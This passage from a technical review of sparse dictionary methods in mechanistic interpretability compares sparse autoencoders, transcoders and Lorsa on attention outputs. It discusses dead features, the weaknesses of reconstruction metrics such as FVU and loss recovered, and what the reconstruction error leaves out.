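The number of dead features is a poor way to choose between dictionaries, because a live feature may still contribute little. Wang and colleagues compared their method, active subspace initialization, with an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. In layer 7, the auxiliary loss left only 98 dead features, compared with 5,308 for the initialization, but its reconstructions were slightly worse. In the largest dictionaries, it also left fewer dead features than the initialization alone but had a higher error. At equal numbers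 of live features, the auxiliary loss was the least efficient of the methods they compared.

Active subspace initialization has a similar limit. In the middle layer it kept about 16,000 more features alive than ordinary training, but reduced the squared reconstruction error by only about 5%.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the additional features were harder to interpret by rating random samples without knowing which dictionary each feature came from. They found a clear pattern, with at most one or two exceptions, in 31 of 50 features from the new method and 30 of 50 from the ordinary SAE. The larger set of live features does not appear less interpretable on average, though samples this small could miss a moderate difference.

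## What the reconstructions leave out

A dictionary can consist entirely of live, interpretable features and still omit information that the model uses. The usual scores measure this omission only roughly, so several groups have studied the reconstruction error directly.

### How a good score can hide a loss

Suppose a model's loss is 3.00. It rises to 3.20 if a researcher zeroes the output of one attention layer, and to 3.04 if the researcher replaces that output with a dictionary's reconstruction. The reconstruction does a fifth of the damage that zeroing does, so loss recovered is 80%. If zeroing the layer had raised the loss to 6.00 instead, the same reconstruction would score

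$$1 - \frac{3.04 - 3.00}{6.00 - 3.00} \approx 98.7\%,$$

although it still raises the loss by 0.04. Kissane and colleagues report 99% for layer 0 of GPT-2 Small and 76% for layer 8, but these scores alone don't establish which reconstruction raises the loss more. Bushnaq and colleagues used a yardstick that doesn't depend on ablation, namely how much training the original model had needed to reach the same loss as their decomposition.

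Variance explained has a similar weakness. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the residual streams of ten models, where a single direction contained between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. They attribute this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. If the dominant direction has a share $w$ of the variance, the FVU splits into

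$$\text{FVU} = w \, \text{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1 - w)\, \text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so their total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) can be low even when they miss much of the remaining variance. In GPT-2, the dominant direction accounts for 97% of the variance, so an SAE that leaves 14% of the remaining variance unexplained has a total FVU of only 0.4%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

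This problem must be smaller for attention outputs, at least in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues found that about three quarters of the 4,096 singular values there are more than 1% of the largest. Variance is proportional to the square of the singular value, so each of these roughly 3,000 directions has at least 0.01% of the strongest direction's variance, and together they have at least 30% of it. The strongest direction therefore accounts for at most about 77% of the total variance. Even if a dictionary reconstructed that direction perfectly, the FVU would understate the error in the other directions by a factor of little more than 4, compared with about 890 in Qwen.

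### Reconstructing a layer and replacing the model

Most reconstruction scores come from replacing one layer and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. A stricter test replaces every layer but gives each replacement the input that the original layer would have received. In the strictest test, each replacement receives the earlier replacements' output, including their errors.

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) replaced the MLPs of an image model with transcoders. The model performed almost as well as before when the transcoders replaced only the late layers, but worse when they replaced every layer at every token. Kamath and colleagues found a similar problem in a language model, where errors from attention dictionaries accumulated until they dominated the attribution graphs.

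A model that reconstructs a layer's output accurately isn't always a good replacement for that layer. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured reconstruction by the FVU of the MLP output, and replacement by the KL divergence, which grows as the replacement model's predictions differ more from the original's. As an alternative to transcoders, they kept only the most active neurons of each MLP in Gemma 3 4B. The output of these neurons had an FVU above 1, worse than always returning the mean.

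Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map to correct this output. The corrected neurons matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though their FVU was still much higher. Further correction terms lowered the FVU but didn't improve the predictions. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't matter for the model's behaviour.

The comparison covers only MLPs, and it somewhat favours the neurons because the linear map was trained directly for low KL divergence. Still, it is a good reason not to choose between Lorsa and an attention SAE by FVU alone, since the method with the higher FVU might be the better replacement.

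Attribution graphs avoid accumulating errors by adding each layer's error back. Part of the explanation therefore consists of error terms that nobody has interpreted. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Marks and colleagues on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, in which about 100 dictionary features and error terms explained most of the model's performance. Removing the error terms for the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

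An error term could matter because it contains information the dictionary lacks, or because it cancels mistakes the dictionary introduced. A comment on the forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* proposes testing this by restoring the linearly predictable part of the error and the rest separately.

### What Lorsa and sparse autoencoders both miss

He and colleagues compared the errors of Lorsa and SAEs trained on the same attention layers. The two methods had high errors in the same layers. They also tended to have high errors on the same tokens, in a sample of 64 tokens in layers 2, 6 and 10 of Pythia-160M. In those three layers, He and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of the two errors on about 10,000 tokens and found what they call a nontrivial correlation.

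In the 768 dimensions of Pythia's residual stream, two unrelated random vectors typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero. The baseline should be somewhat higher for attention outputs, because attention outputs vary mainly along fewer directions. If the two errors had the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.5, and each were the sum of a shared part and an unrelated part, the shared part would make up half of each squared error.

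The error that Lorsa and the SAE share is unlikely to come from Lorsa's difficulty in learning where to attend, because an SAE doesn't have to learn this. He et al. suggest that both methods miss very rare features, or nonlinear or dense components of the activations. They also raise the possibility of "universal dark matter", meaning that sparse dictionaries of every kind leave out the same things.

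The correlation on individual tokens is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. Attention outputs with large norms tend to leave large errors whatever the method, so a useful control would be to divide each error's norm by the output's norm. Both methods also keep a fixed number of active units, so both should do badly on tokens where the layer moves many things at once. The correlation in direction is harder to explain this way. Comparing it with the correlation between two SAEs trained from different initializations would show how much of the overlap is common to any pair of dictionaries.

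### Splitting the error into parts

The most detailed study of SAE error covers the residual stream. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined open dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a linear map that predicts the error vector $\varepsilon(x)$ from the activation $x$, then split the error into the part this map predicts and the part it doesn't:

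$$\varepsilon(x) = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{\bigl(\varepsilon(x) - Bx\bigr)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}.$$

If a dictionary has no features in some ten-dimensional subspace, the error includes the whole component of $x$ in that subspace. This component is a projection of $x$, so it is a linear function of $x$. If the encoder instead gives a feature the wrong activation because another feature overlaps with it, the resulting error depends on which features are active, and a linear map can't predict it well.

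The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the dictionary. The error's squared length was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained. In Gemma 2 9B, the activation's length alone was a much worse predictor than the full activation, so large activations are not the main reason for large errors there.

Larger dictionaries had less linear error. But in the middle layers of both Gemma models, nonlinear error stayed about the same as the dictionary grew with L0 held fixed. In some other layers it fell slightly. Small and large dictionaries also reconstructed the same tokens poorly, which suggests that the similar pattern in Lorsa and attention SAEs may have nothing to do with attention.

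Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources: features the dictionary hasn't learned, dense components that no small set of features can describe, and mistakes the SAE introduces. They think the first two make up most of the linear error and the third most of the nonlinear error. To test this, they trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear errors separately. The SAE for the nonlinear error left a higher fraction of variance unexplained (0.59 compared with 0.54), and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small but in the expected direction. The nonlinear error still matters, because both kinds of error damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

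*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports the same account with SAEs trained only on clinical text. These SAEs had smaller reconstruction errors than the general-purpose SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, and less of the error was linearly predictable. An SAE trained on one subject apparently has room for features that a general-purpose one leaves out.

Engels and colleagues did not split the error of any attention dictionary. Their only experiment involving one used the output of a layer 19 attention SAE, among other earlier components, to predict the error of a layer 20 residual-stream SAE, and each component explained 6 to 10% of that error. So far, there is evidence that errors on attention outputs are correlated between methods, but none on how much of the error is linear or whether any part of it stays constant as dictionaries grow.

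### Four possible omissions

| Possible omission | Evidence from other activations or synthetic data | Evidence from attention dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or rare features | Strong | Strong for one head, suggestive elsewhere |
| Dense or position-related components | Strong for dense components in the residual stream | Indirect |
| Multidimensional units cut into single directions | Moderate | Good for splitting, little for lost variance |
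| Computation spread over layers | Weak as a cause of error | Indirect |

Dictionaries miss weak and rare features because omitting them adds little to the reconstruction error that training minimizes. Omitting a feature that is active with strength $a$ on a share $p$ of tokens adds about $p\,a^2$ to the average squared error. A feature with strength 4 on 1% of tokens adds 0.16 when omitted, while one with strength 1 on 0.01% of tokens adds 0.0001. Splitting the first feature into several variants can often reduce the error more than learning the second.

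*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested how many features SAEs recover from synthetic activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more frequent than others, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but TopK SAEs recovered only 43% of the features and the other three types 7 to 9%, mostly the most frequent ones. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while a closely related type explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 features. How many features a dictionary misses therefore depends heavily on how it is trained, and the variance explained is a poor indicator of that number.

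The clearest case of attention SAEs missing a weak feature is in name mover 10.0, where a stronger signal occluded repeated names. Shrinking that signal confirmed the cause. Weak features may also explain the poor reconstructions of GPT-2 Small's later layers on indirect object identification, but this is less certain.

Dense components are hard for a sparse dictionary to represent because they use up active features on every token. Delisle and Tan examined how TopK SAEs handle the dominant direction in the residual stream. In five of the ten models, no single feature represented it. In every model, 38 to 106 features each pointed partly along it, and their other components could cancel out. Almost none of these features recurred when they retrained the SAE from a different starting point. Yet in the worst-affected models, these features included most of those whose ablation did the most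 damage. Ablating one does damage largely by disturbing the cancellation, so a feature can appear important without representing anything in particular.

There is no comparable result for attention outputs. The query piece that Bushnaq and colleagues link to recent tokens is active on more than 96% of tokens, but this doesn't show that attention has dense units too. A head can attend to the previous token everywhere and still move sparse information, since a feature such as "the previous token is 'can'" is rarely active. The role of position is also unclear, because the rise in Gemma 2's attention errors early in a text may only reflect how much earlier text is available. Engels and colleagues excluded the first 200 tokens from their tests to avoid effects of position, so their results don't help answer this question.

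Splitting a multidimensional unit into single directions does not necessarily cause reconstruction error. Suppose a unit writes points on a circle and the dictionary has eight evenly spaced directions. If only one direction can be active at a time, the reconstruction misses about 5% of the variance on average. With 16 directions, this falls to 1.3%. If two neighbouring directions can be active together, the reconstruction is exact.

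The number of features needed to reconstruct a unit grows quickly with the number of dimensions it writes to. A unit that writes to 20 dimensions may need 20 active features for an exact reconstruction, almost a third of the 64 heads that Lorsa allows per token in Pythia-160M. Covering the same space with one active feature at a time would require a number of features that grows exponentially with the dimension. Dictionaries for attention split induction into many features and lose the information that those features belong together. Nobody has measured how much of the dictionaries' error comes from units that write to many dimensions.

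Computation spread over several layers is the least likely of the four to increase a single layer's error. Suppose one layer writes 3 along some direction and a later layer writes −2.5, leaving 0.5. Two separate dictionaries could reconstruct both outputs perfectly, but neither would represent the subtraction. This failure of explanation would not show up in any single layer's reconstruction score. The evidence that attention contains units spread over several layers is indirect.

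### When the directions are wrong

An SAE has to learn a set of directions and work out which of them are active on each token. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested which task causes more trouble. They generated each activation by summing a few directions from a known set of up to 10,000. They compared the usual encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse combination separately for each activation.

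FISTA recovered the active features almost perfectly at every size when given the true directions, but did hardly better than an SAE's own encoder when given the directions the SAE had learned. Many of those directions were substantially wrong, and a better search can't correct them. More training data didn't solve the problem for SAEs either. A classical method that alternates between finding activations and updating directions did much better than SAEs with up to about 500 features, but its directions were also poor at 5,000.

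This fits a result on real activations. Engels and colleagues kept the directions of existing SAEs but replaced the encoder with a more powerful search, which reduced total FVU by only 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Neither experiment used attention outputs, and the synthetic activations were exact sums of sparse features, which real ones may not be. Together, the experiments suggest that a better encoder alone would recover little of what attention SAEs miss. The same problem could affect Lorsa, which has to learn its output directions along with its other parameters.

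Changing the training objective can improve the directions without making the dictionary larger. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2, the share of its 50 most important features that recurred in another training run rose from 6% to 95%. Sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%, so the difference would not have been visible in either score.

### What a larger dictionary could fix

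A larger dictionary should help most with rare features, because it has room for features that reduce the error only slightly. It should also help with units of two or three dimensions, which a moderate number of directions can cover well. In attention layers, the gain may be smaller than expected from the dictionary's size, since many of the added features can end up dead.

Many of the added features may also be arbitrary. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of MLP transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other transcoder. With a million, only 22,000 did. Bushnaq and colleagues instead split a model's weights into pieces. According to Shi and colleagues, the number of live pieces barely changed as the number available rose eightfold, whereas transcoders for the same model kept gaining live features. A stable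 count is some evidence that a method has found units of the model, but those units could still contain errors.

Dense components need a separate channel. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the SAE's output. At the same sparsity, this reduced the error outside that direction by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1 to 5% in the other models they tested. No direction is as dominant in attention outputs, so the channel might need several dimensions, and the gain could be small.

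Units with many dimensions need features that can write to more than one direction. Shi and colleagues describe a preliminary design by Lindsey and colleagues in which each unit applies a low-rank map to the residual stream and is active on only a few inputs. Multi-token transcoders with features of different sizes would do something similar for attention.

To capture computation spread over several layers, a dictionary has to cover those layers together. A crosscoder does this with features that read from and write to several layers. In an 18-layer model, it had a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of features, but in large training runs it needed about twice the compute to reach the same loss. Joint training can also introduce spurious connections. In two cross-layer transcoders for MLPs, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the features that wrote most to later layers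 were the least similar to any of the model's own neurons. They regard this as preliminary evidence that those connections do not reflect the original computation.
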